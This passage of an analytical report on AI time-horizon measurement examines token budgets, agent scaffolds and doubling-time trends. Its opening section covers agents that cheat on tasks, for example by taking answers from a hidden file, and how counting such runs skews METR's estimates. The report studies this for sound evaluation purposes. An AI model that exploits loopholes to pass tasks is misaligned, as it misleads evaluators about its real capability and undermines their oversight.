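| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose an agent attempts a task six times, with one honest success, two honest failures and three cheating runs. Its success rate is 17% if the cheating runs count as failures, 33% if the evaluator discards them, and 67% if they count as successes. If the agent cheats in all six runs, the three rules give 0%, no result and 100%, respectively.

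Counting runs that exploit a loophole as failures is right for measuring how often the agent does the task as intended. But it probably underestimates what the agent could do, because some of those runs might have succeeded honestly if the loophole hadn't been there. Counting them as successes probably overestimates it, because finding an answer in a hidden file is weak evidence that the agent could have worked it out.

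Discarding the cheating runs is correct only if they would otherwise have succeeded as often as the honest ones. An agent may be more likely to cheat when it is struggling, in which case the remaining runs overstate its ability. Discarding also left METR without any data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the horizon. This helps explain the extremely wide interval, whose upper end equals more than five years of full-time work.

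METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks based instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

The effect of counting cheating as success can also depend on the token budget, because an agent with more tokens has more time to look for loopholes as well as honest solutions. If cheating counts as success, the success rate could keep rising with the budget even if the agent's ability to do the tasks honestly had levelled off.

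METR would probably have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks to get a usable estimate. Rewording the instructions might also help, since METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. But either change would alter the test, so a fair comparison would require rerunning at least some earlier models too.

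## What changing the scaffold does

The scaffold includes the prompts that METR suspects affect how often a model cheats. It also determines what the model reads before each action and what happens when the record of a run gets too long. Two evaluators can use the same model, tasks and token budget and still measure different horizons because their scaffolds differ.

### How each scaffold chooses the next action

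METR mostly uses ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is the basic agent loop, in which the model takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next one.

Triframe calls the model many times for each action. An advisor first suggests a strategy. Several copies of the model then propose actions in parallel, several more compare the proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. The agent can therefore reject a bad action before it does damage, but each action uses more tokens. METR originally built Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

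Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the main agent can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. According to *MS-Eval* (2026), each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can read at once), a specialised prompt and a restricted set of tools, and returns only its results. The main agent can therefore locate a function without reading every file the subagent searched. *MS-Eval* lists Codex among the products that now support subagents, so METR's February 2026 description of Codex may not fit newer versions.

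Both products have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. The products' developers have also optimized them for their own models, whereas METR has not tuned ReAct or Triframe for any model family.

### Making a large budget usable

An agent can use all of a large token budget only if its scaffold can keep a long run going. In the earlier example, the record grows by 1,000 tokens per step, so it fills a context window of 200,000 tokens after 200 steps, when the agent has used about 20 million tokens. If the scaffold can't shorten the record, the run ends there, and the other 30 million tokens of a 50 million token budget go unused.

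One solution is rolling truncation, which deletes the oldest messages. Another is compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. Compacting earlier gives the agent more steps for the same token budget, because the model rereads the record at every step. If each summary takes up 10,000 tokens, an agent with a budget of 50 million tokens gets about 520 steps when the scaffold compacts at 200,000 tokens, and about 730 when it compacts at 130,000. But the second agent depends on five summaries instead of two, and each one may leave out something important.

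OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example of how much memory can affect an agent's score. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to work out. The official scaffold deleted the oldest messages once the message history passed 175,000 characters and discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. This is a developer's test of its own model, and OpenAI reports only the combined gain from the two changes. Still, a bigger token budget would probably have helped little while the scaffold kept deleting what the agent had worked out.

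Scaffolds can also send token-usage messages, which tell the agent how much of its budget is left. An agent that knows it has plenty left can keep testing its work, but it may stop early anyway. *Knowing is not enough; we must apply*, a forum post, describes agents with a budget of data labels instead of tokens. As the budget grew, they used more labels but a smaller share of the budget, so the post also covers attempts to push them to use more by changing the scaffold.

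### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

METR had already measured time horizons on the newer suite for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. For its February 2026 test, it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, adding token-usage messages and automatic retries for requests that timed out.

METR looked for tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did far worse than METR's own scaffolds, and read those runs for technical faults. In some runs, the scorer had marked correct answers wrong because of extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. This check could only find faults that had hurt Claude Code or Codex, so if anything it favoured them.

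METR compared the horizons using bootstrap samples, the same random redraws that give its 95% intervals. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of samples, which is effectively a tie. For GPT-5, Codex had the longer horizon in 14.5% of samples and Triframe in about 85%. That leans towards Triframe, but significance at the usual 5% level would require one scaffold to have the longer horizon in at least 97.5% of samples.

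These percentages show how consistently one scaffold beats the other, not by how much. If the estimates are noisy, two scaffolds can appear tied even when their horizons differ greatly. METR gives 95% intervals of 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. The table assumes that the horizons in Claude Code and Codex are as uncertain as these. It shows roughly which ratios between the two horizons are compatible with METR's percentages, depending on how strongly the errors in the two estimates are correlated.

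| Correlation of errors | Opus 4.5: Claude Code relative to ReAct | GPT-5: Codex relative to Triframe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 to 2.8 times | 0.22 to 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.48 to 2.1 times | 0.34 to 1.4 times |
| 0.8 | 0.63 to 1.6 times | 0.50 to 1.2 times |

The bottom row is probably the most realistic. METR considers the errors in its measurements highly correlated, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which is the same for both scaffolds. If so, Claude Code is unlikely to double Opus 4.5's horizon, but a gain of 30 or 40% is still possible.

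METR's earlier tests gave similar results. It tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and saw no major improvement. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a horizon of less than an hour in Codex, compared with two hours 42 minutes in METR's default scaffold. A simple scaffold with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than the default, though METR had spent much less time refining it. METR couldn't run these two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks as the default, but that alone can't explain why the default's horizon was more than 2.7 times as long as Codex's. If commercial scaffolds typically doubled horizons, at least one of these tests should have shown it.

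In METR's preliminary results for the combinations it left out, Opus 4.5 seems to do better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 seems to do better in Triframe. If so, Claude Code and Codex were each compared with the stronger of METR's two scaffolds, and an evaluator who used a single scaffold for both models would put one of them at a disadvantage. METR reduces this problem by using its development tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, but the comparison is fair only if every model gets similar effort. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, points out that for the original time horizon paper, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the rest.

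Some failures in METR's runs came from habits that make more sense with a user present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by reporting to a user who didn't exist and offering to save the changes to version control. Other failures look like poor judgement. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, noticed at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. On a task that limited how many times it could query a function, it wasted most of the queries in a script that didn't print the results.

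METR thinks that extra prompting not to give up early could moderately improve the products' results. It also thinks GPT-5-Codex might suit Codex much better than GPT-5 does, but doubts that the better fit would more than double the horizon. The tie for Opus 4.5 probably isn't due to a lack of tokens, since quadrupling the budget barely changed its horizon.

### The move from Vivaria to Inspect

METR got a second comparison when it moved its evaluations from Vivaria, a platform it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source platform from AISI. On Vivaria, METR had mostly used the scaffolds Triframe and Modular, the latter very similar to ReAct. To check whether the move affected its results, METR estimated time horizons for five models on both platforms, using the tasks from the original suite.

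| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

Every Inspect estimate is well inside the 95% interval for the same model on Vivaria. But those intervals are too wide for this comparison, because they allow for a different choice of tasks and METR used the same tasks on both platforms. METR therefore ran a paired t-test for each model, subtracting one platform's success rate from the other's on each task and checking whether the average difference could plausibly be zero. The subtraction keeps tasks that are hard on both platforms from adding noise.

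GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower under Inspect than under Vivaria. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. The lower scores don't seem to come from a few broken tasks. Average scores were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant on only three, which could happen by chance among 170 tasks.

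Changing the scaffold shifted Sonnet 4.5's horizon twice as much as o3's, but Sonnet 4.5's scores didn't differ significantly between scaffolds. This can happen because the t-test averages over all tasks, whereas the horizon depends mostly on tasks near the point where success falls to 50%. A few lucky or unlucky runs on those tasks can change the horizon considerably.

METR also ran three of the models on the newer suite on both platforms. GPT-4o's horizon was six minutes on Vivaria and five on Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. Switching to Inspect had shortened o3's horizon on the original tasks, but it lengthened it by 3% on the newer suite. The earlier drop may have been partly luck, or it may have depended on some of the 68 original tasks that METR had since removed or revised. Across both experiments, the largest change in any model's horizon was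 about a third.

### Progress in commercial products

Many software engineers credit much of the progress since early 2025 to the scaffolds Claude Code and Codex, not only to the models inside them. If they are right, a time-horizon chart based mostly on the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds should underestimate what AI agents can do.

METR's explanation for why the products don't do better is that people mostly use them interactively and often check the agent's work, while agents in METR's tasks work alone. The real tasks are probably also somewhat different from those in the suite. A product that presents its changes clearly and stops at the right moment to ask a question can save its user hours, but those features don't help when there is no user. Both sides could therefore be right, and METR's horizons leave out a kind of progress that matters a lot to users.

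METR (2024) gave reason to expect larger gains from better models than from better scaffolds. It tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents on 195 tasks, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task. OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's success rate in the same basic scaffold from about 5% to 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step and choose the one rated highest by a model trained on human ratings. These changes raised the rate only to 38%, which wasn't a statistically significant increase. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one. METR hadn't told the agents their budgets, so it could use the same runs to calculate their scores at smaller budgets without worrying that they had paced themselves.

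Training and scaffolding are harder to separate now. OpenAI says it trains its models with the same retained reasoning and compaction that they use in Codex. A scaffold without these features therefore tests a model in conditions it didn't train for. METR says OpenAI gave it a guide for outside evaluators on setting up Codex, along with access to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's published comparison covers only GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, so it is weak evidence about models trained more closely with their developers' scaffolds.

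### Other comparisons from 2026

The gap between scaffolds has narrowed on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from open-source projects. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6 to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Opus 4 and 4.5 scored from 73.2 to 77.6%. Some of the second range reflects differences between the two models. More complex scaffolds did not reliably score higher. This suggests that newer models depend less on their scaffold, at least on tasks they already mostly solve.

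Starace tested this idea on GAIA and found no such pattern. GAIA is a set of questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. He compared ReAct with two more structured scaffolds across five models. One scaffold, loosely based on Triframe, has a planner, an actor and a rater. The other writes a complete plan before acting. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, larger than for the weaker Claude models, but only six points for GPT-5.5.

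The 28-point gap probably overstates the effect of the scaffold's structure. It excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain some of its disadvantage. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which makes a separate planning step more valuable. By contrast, ReAct did better than Triframe in METR's preliminary result for Opus 4.5.

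Changing the scaffold can affect token use more than success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most eight percentage points, but tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40 between OpenCode and Goose. A token budget that is more than enough for one scaffold could therefore be far too small for another.

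But the factor of 40 is doubtful. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's figure is roughly 14,000 tokens per attempted task, or about 750 per turn. That is too low if the scaffold sends the instructions and the whole record at every turn, so Goose may count tokens differently. Vats and Golev say differences in token accounting may be a cause, although they consider the ratio robust. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, for which they counted tokens in the same way, differed in token use by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8 and had identical success rates.

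*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for long tasks. Agents attempted 36 AI research and engineering tasks three times each, with time limits of two to 12 hours. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7-Code all ran in Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, and GPT-5.5 and Kimi also ran in their own developers' scaffolds. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model's best score from three runs differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds. The average of three runs was more sensitive, rising by 0.055 for Kimi and 0.019 for GPT-5.5 when they moved from Claude Code to their developers' scaffolds. The ranking of the three models never changed.

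The four scaffolds in the study mainly affected how reliably an agent found a good solution, and had less effect on how good its best solution was. A gain in reliability would show up in METR's horizons, because METR averages over runs, but mostly not in best-of-k scores. All four scaffolds are full coding tools, so the study doesn't show how such tools compare with ReAct.

Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 revise the prompts and rules of Claude Code for LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese company Meituan. After four rounds, LongCat's average score had risen by 0.12 on the three tasks used for tuning and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind, but it had not clearly improved on different kinds of tasks. METR's tuning on a development set may likewise help mostly on test tasks that resemble the development tasks.

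*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports a much larger gain from adding a layer to Claude Code that tracks the state of a task. On long computer-use tasks, the layer raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's success rate from 51.8% to 80.7%. The average score for partial progress rose only from 0.702 to 0.835, so many of the runs that became successes must already have been close to finished. The test comes from the scaffold's own developers, but it shows that existing commercial scaffolds don't necessarily get the most out of a model.

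### Several agents on one task

Splitting work among agents could help where a single agent can't make use of a larger budget. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) compared this with raising a single agent's iteration limit on PaperBench, where agents replicate AI research papers. Doubling the limit from 100 to 200 barely changed MiniMax 2.5's score, but using several agents raised it by more than 25 percentage points. This fits the earlier finding that long runs can stall well before their tokens run out. But the limit was on iterations rather than tokens, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better for a fixed token budget.

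*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) found smaller and less consistent gains from pairing a planner with an executor. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair scored 6.8 points higher than a single agent on one business system and slightly lower on another. The pair did better than the single agent on 24 tasks in the first system, and 13 of these were of the hardest type, with several interdependent steps. The planner often spent much of its budget exploring the system before writing a plan, and found information that a single agent was more likely to miss.

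*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, recommends a single agent for most coding. It cites an estimate that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Measuring a time horizon for such a system requires counting every subagent's tokens. If the budget covered only the main agent, delegating work would look more efficient even when the whole system used more tokens.

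## Whether the doubling time survives a change of budget

Forecasts depend more on how fast horizons grow than on any single model's horizon. In METR's note on the method's limits, one of the 2025 time horizon paper's main authors ranks the slope of the long-run trend among the paper's most important results, above the exact horizon of any particular model. A small token budget shortens horizons, but it changes the slope only if it shortens some models' horizons by a larger factor than others'.

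Take two budgets, and let m be the factor by which the larger one multiplies a model's horizon. On the logarithmic scale of a trend chart, this moves the model's point up by log₂ m doublings. If m is the same for every model, all the points move up equally and the slope doesn't change. If m differs between release dates, the slope changes as follows:

1/T₂ = 1/T₁ + g

T₁ and T₂ are the doubling times in years at the smaller and larger budget, and g is the number of times m doubles per year. For example, if horizons double every six months at the smaller budget and m doubles every two years, then 1/T₂ = 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so T₂ is 0.4 years, or 4.8 months. If m shrinks from one release to the next, g is negative and the larger budget gives a longer doubling time.

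The invented agent with a four-hour horizon can serve as the second of three yearly releases. The first and third have uncapped horizons of one hour and 16 hours. All three need a median of 1 million tokens per human hour.

| Release | No cap | 50 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 hour | 1 hour | 0.76 hours |
| Second year | 4 hours | 3.95 hours | 1.5 hours |
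| Third year | 16 hours | 13 hours | 2.1 hours |

Without a token cap, the horizon doubles every six months. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the doubling time is about 12 months in the first year and 25 in the second, so progress seems to slow down although the models improve at a steady rate. Under this cap, no later model with the same token needs could get past a horizon of 2.5 hours. With a cap of 50 million tokens, the same slowdown has only just begun by the third year.

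The cap would not change the slope if the tokens needed per human hour fell as fast as horizons grew. If each release needs a quarter as many tokens per human hour as the one before, a task at each model's uncapped horizon always takes the same number of tokens. The cap then always cuts the horizon to 76% of its uncapped length, and the doubling time stays at six months.

If new models only needed fewer tokens for the same tasks and gained no new abilities, the measured horizon would grow more slowly at larger budgets, because using fewer tokens lengthens the horizon under a tight cap but does little where the success curve has already flattened. METR (2026) considers this case in its July note on measures of capability. If every new model reached each score with the same fraction of its predecessor's tokens, that fraction would be enough to describe progress. But METR sees some reason to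 think that new models improve disproportionately at high budgets, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached with any number of tokens.

### AISI's trend at two budgets

Only AISI has directly measured how the token budget affects a published horizon trend, using its cyber tasks. For models released in the year before July 2026, AISI found that the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

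A slope 1.6 times as steep divides the doubling time by 1.6. AISI earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens, which would become about 2.9 months at 50 million. Horizons would then grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. These figures are only illustrative, because AISI fitted the 4.7 months to models from late 2024 to February 2026, a different period from the one used to estimate the 60% steeper slope.

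On the same illustrative numbers, m would have grown about 2.9-fold in a year, from about 2.4 to about seven. The current value is for the frontier, where the larger budget raises the 80% horizon from two hours to 14. Over the same year, the elasticity of the horizon with respect to the budget would have risen from about 0.3 to 0.65.

The two sets of horizons that AISI reports suggest a smaller difference. Its unnamed recent model has a horizon of about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens and four hours at 50 million. From that model to the frontier, the horizon grows threefold at the smaller budget and 3.5-fold at the larger one, so the slope is only 14% steeper at the larger budget. Because the figures are heavily rounded, the slope could be anywhere from 19% shallower to 68% steeper, a range that includes the 60%. But if the 60% is right, most of the difference probably comes from the older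 models in the series.

The result also depends on the 14-hour horizon, which is probably longer than any task in AISI's suite. With just two models a year apart, the slope at 50 million tokens would be about 20% steeper than at 2.5 million if the newer model's true horizon at the larger budget were seven hours, and about twice as steep if it were 28 hours. A line through several models is less sensitive to its last point, but AISI reports no uncertainty interval for the 60%.

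Token censoring may also exaggerate the difference, since it probably makes horizons at small budgets too short. If newer models adapt to their budgets more than older ones do, censoring makes the newer models' horizons too short by a larger factor, and the trend at 2.5 million tokens looks flatter than it would with a real cap.

The direction of the effect still seems credible, because newer models also had steeper success curves on these tasks. The effect complicates a comparison that AISI made in May 2026. AISI fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons on software tasks, starting from o1-preview, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. AISI described this as close to its own 4.7 months on cyber tasks. But AISI knew that its cyber budget was tight, whereas METR tries to give each model enough tokens. With generous budgets for both, cyber horizons would probably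 grow faster than software horizons.

### Why larger budgets favour newer models

AISI divides progress into reach, reliability and efficiency. McFadyen and colleagues define a model's reach as the share of tasks it solves in at least two of five runs. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens needed to solve a task. The table shows the estimated gains from the oldest model to the newest, in percentage points, on tasks of average difficulty.

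| Suite | Gain in reach | Gain in reliability |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks | 49 | 22 |
| FrontierMath | 63 | 61 |
| TerminalBench | 25 | 15 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 4 | 10 |

FrontierMath's figures are rough because it contributed only 12 tasks. Newer models also used fewer output tokens on the cyber tasks and both software benchmarks, with by far the largest drop on the cyber tasks, but showed no clear drop on FrontierMath.

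A gain in reach tends to increase m, because the newly solved tasks are usually harder and many need more tokens than a small budget allows. A gain in efficiency reduces m by fitting more of those tasks into the small budget. A gain in reliability can lengthen the horizon at either budget. SWE-Bench Pro is the benchmark where reach hardly grew and success was nearly flat beyond 16 million tokens, so there is little reason to expect a larger budget to change the trend there.

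On the cyber tasks, time horizons seem to have grown faster than token efficiency. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens per solution as the oldest, so horizons could have grown fourfold without the token cap becoming more restrictive. In the illustration above, they grew about 17-fold at 50 million tokens. A task at the frontier model's horizon would therefore need about four times as many tokens as one at the horizon of its predecessor a year earlier. This assumes that total tokens fell as much as output tokens and that token needs are proportional to human time. McFadyen and colleagues found similar efficiency gains when they looked only at tasks that every model could solve, so the estimated saving doesn't depend on newer models solving harder tasks.

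Redwood Research's post on inference scaling describes how such a pattern could arise. According to the post, an agent's horizon should at first rise in proportion to spending, as it does for people, and then level off at a point that depends on the model, with more capable models leveling off at higher budgets. If the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, an older model that levels off at 5 million would double its horizon, while a newer one whose horizon is still rising proportionally at 50 million would lengthen it 20-fold.

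If this is right, m will stop growing at 20, once new models are in the proportional range at both budgets. The two trends would then have the same slope again, and both would reflect only how quickly models become more efficient with tokens. With m at seven and growing 2.9-fold a year, it would reach 20 in about another year, so the 60% may be temporary. An evaluator could still restore the difference in slope by comparing 50 million tokens with 1 billion.

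*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that scores have risen and the largest useful token budget has grown, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. The lack of a trend differs from AISI's result on cyber tasks but resembles the weak relation between release date and slope on SWE-Bench Pro. Even with a constant gain per token, m would grow if newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones had stopped improving.

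*Think Fast* (2026) tested an extreme case by measuring horizons for models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. It expressed the length of each question as the minimum number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed for it. The horizon in tokens doubled every 437 days (interval 341 to 571). Under the paper's relation between reasoning tokens and human time, the doubling time would be about 510 days in human time, roughly four times METR's figure for software tasks since 2023. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so reasoning tokens can't account for the whole gap. But if recent progress has come largely from making better use of tokens, horizons measured without written reasoning should grow much more slowly.

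### When newer models get larger budgets

Raising the budget with each release introduces the opposite bias, because some of the measured growth then comes from the budget. At AISI's elasticity of 0.65, doubling the budget every year multiplies the measured horizon by 2^0.65, or about 1.6, each year even if the models don't improve. If horizons double every six months at a fixed budget, the measured doubling time would then be about 4.5 months.

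METR has generally raised its token limits. They seem to have gone from about 2 million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 16 million for o3 two months later, and then to 32 million for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although Opus 4.5 first had 8 million. AISI's elasticity can't apply to all of this increase. If it did, the eightfold rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 would by itself have made the horizon almost four times as long, but METR measured an increase from 56 to only 94 minutes. That would mean that o3 had less than half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at equal budgets, which is very unlikely. A limit of 2 million tokens was probably close to enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

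According to METR's July note, the token limits in the 2025 paper were set high enough for success to plateau, so METR's series isn't meant to show a trend at one fixed budget. If every model has more tokens than it can use, raising the limit for later models adds nothing to the measured growth.

The rerun of Opus 4.5 with four times the tokens suggests that this approach worked for at least one leading model of late 2025. At METR's published rate since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, horizons would have doubled a little over six times between the releases of GPT-4o and Opus 4.5. Even if "barely changed" allowed for a horizon 20% longer, adding that to the last horizon would only shorten the doubling time to about 85 days. The rerun doesn't show whether the approach works for models with horizons of 12 hours or more.

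Older models might also have done better with today's budgets, which would raise the early part of the trend and make it less steep. In the invented series, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the first model's horizon by about 30% and the second's by 160%. Older models also gained less in AISI's first long cyber runs.

When METR re-estimated time horizons for version 1.1 of its suite, those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose by 7%. These changes give no sign that earlier token limits had held the older models back, but they are weak evidence because METR changed both the tasks and the platform and doesn't report token limits for the new runs. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available, so nobody outside the companies can now test the whole series with larger budgets.

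The effect of a budget change on the doubling time also depends on the length of the period measured. Suppose a larger budget doubled the newest model's horizon and left the oldest model's unchanged. In a two-point trend over the six years from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the extra doubling would shorten a doubling time of 207 days to about 189. Over a single year, it would shorten a doubling time of 89 days to 71. Forecasts based on the recent, faster trend are much more sensitive to budget effects than forecasts based on the whole series.

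### The same models in different scaffolds

METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect allows a similar test for scaffolds, because METR ran some of the same models on both. The table gives doubling times calculated from the horizons and release dates of the two models named in each row.

| Models | Task suite | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 | Original | 113 days | 102 days |
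| GPT-4o to o3 | Original | 101 days | 91 days |
| GPT-4o to o3 | Version 1.1 | 79 days | 74 days |

The differences between platforms are well within the noise of a two-point trend. Over the 18 months from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the measured time horizon grew by about half a doubling more on Inspect than on Vivaria, mostly because GPT-4o did worse on Inspect. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 on Inspect alone spans more than three and a half doublings, though only part of that uncertainty applies when comparing platforms on the same tasks.

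Changing the tasks made a larger difference. From GPT-4o to o3, the doubling time is about 20% shorter on the newer suite with either platform. METR applied each platform to all the models, so the comparison doesn't test what would happen if evaluators improved their scaffolds over time and never reran the older models. That would add scaffold progress to the trend, just as rising budgets add token growth.

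### Tasks, models and starting dates

Other choices change the doubling time by about as much as AISI's larger budget does. The table converts these effects into changes in slope, where positive numbers mean faster growth.

| What changed | Doubling time | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | 4.7 to 2.9 months (illustration) | +60% |
| AISI, November 2025 estimate to February 2026 estimate | 8 to 4.7 months | +70% |
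| AISI, one model left out | 4.7 to 4.1 or 5.0 months | +15% or −6% |
| METR, original suite to version 1.1, since 2023 | 165 to 131 days | +26% |
| METR, version 1.1, starting in 2024 instead of 2023 | 131 to 89 days | +48% |
| METR, Vivaria to Inspect, two models | 113 to 102 days | +10% |

AISI's leave-one-out test removes each model in turn and refits the trend line. Removing any single model changes the doubling time by at most a quarter as much as changing the budget does. But the test covers only the models available in February 2026, so it gives little indication of how newer models will affect the trend. AISI's estimate of the doubling time had already almost halved since the previous November, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even that faster trend.

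METR's new suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 because the estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer ones rose. The 95% intervals overlap, at 129 to 211 days for the old suite and 107 to 161 days for the new one. METR cautions that these intervals describe what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks. It thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the newer trend measures a slightly different quantity.

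The choice of starting date used to matter less. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and growth on its longer tasks from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of that rate. According to METR's note, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out, compared with the factor of 2.4 that a seven-month doubling time would have given.

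### How the fit affects the slope

METR's doubling times of 131 and 89 days date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in the fit behind them, a penalty on β² that made every success curve slightly too flat. The penalty tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, which made the trend too steep. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If it reduced Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% and left GPT-4o's unchanged, a doubling time of 89 days between them would become about 93 days.

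The penalty in AISI's fit may have a different form, but it too has the most effect when there are few failures. Newer models and runs with the larger budget more often have few failures, and these are where AISI finds the extra growth.

When METR fitted other reasonable curves to the same data, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. Lowering the last 50% horizon by 35% would lengthen the 89-day doubling time to about 98 days. For 80% horizons, the doubling time would get shorter. A logistic curve with one shared value of β for all models gave the best predictions for held-out groups of tasks.

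The standard fit is unusually sensitive to results on short tasks. An occasional failure on a very easy task flattens the fitted curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. When METR replaced every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. A larger budget that turned a few failures on short tasks into successes could therefore shorten the measured 50% horizon, so an evaluator who compares two budgets should check that the result holds with more than one kind of curve.

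Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans probably exaggerate recent growth in time horizons. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length. With errors this large, the tasks estimated to be longest are more likely to be overestimated than underestimated. Correcting for this could reduce Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the correction. It had no substantial effect on models before Opus 4.5. Excluding public tasks also reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, while most other models' horizons rose or fell by 5 to 10%.

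Most of these corrections lengthen the doubling time because they shorten the newest models' 50% horizons by the largest factor. A larger token budget would probably shorten the doubling time, if it had any effect. The two kinds of error could partly cancel, which would make METR's published slope look more robust than the horizons it is based on. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changes by less than 10%, but varied only the human times, not the budgets.

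Doubling the time a task takes humans may not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a flexible curve that lets difficulty for AI rise unevenly with human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

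If extra tokens raise the difficulty that two models can handle by the same amount, they lengthen the horizon more for a model in the flat range than for one beyond it. On METR's tasks, m could then be larger for some 2024 models than for 2026 models, and a larger budget would make the trend less steep. AISI's cyber tasks may have no such flat range, so we can't assume the 60% applies to software.

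A single doubling time also assumes that growth has been exponential. The forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted several trend shapes to METR's data and found that they match closely over past data but give very different forecasts. A tight budget cap can bend an exponential trend downward, as in the invented series, and budgets that grow at an accelerating rate can bend it upward. Since the data don't settle the shape of the trend, they can't rule out such bends.

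### Refitting METR's trend at several budgets

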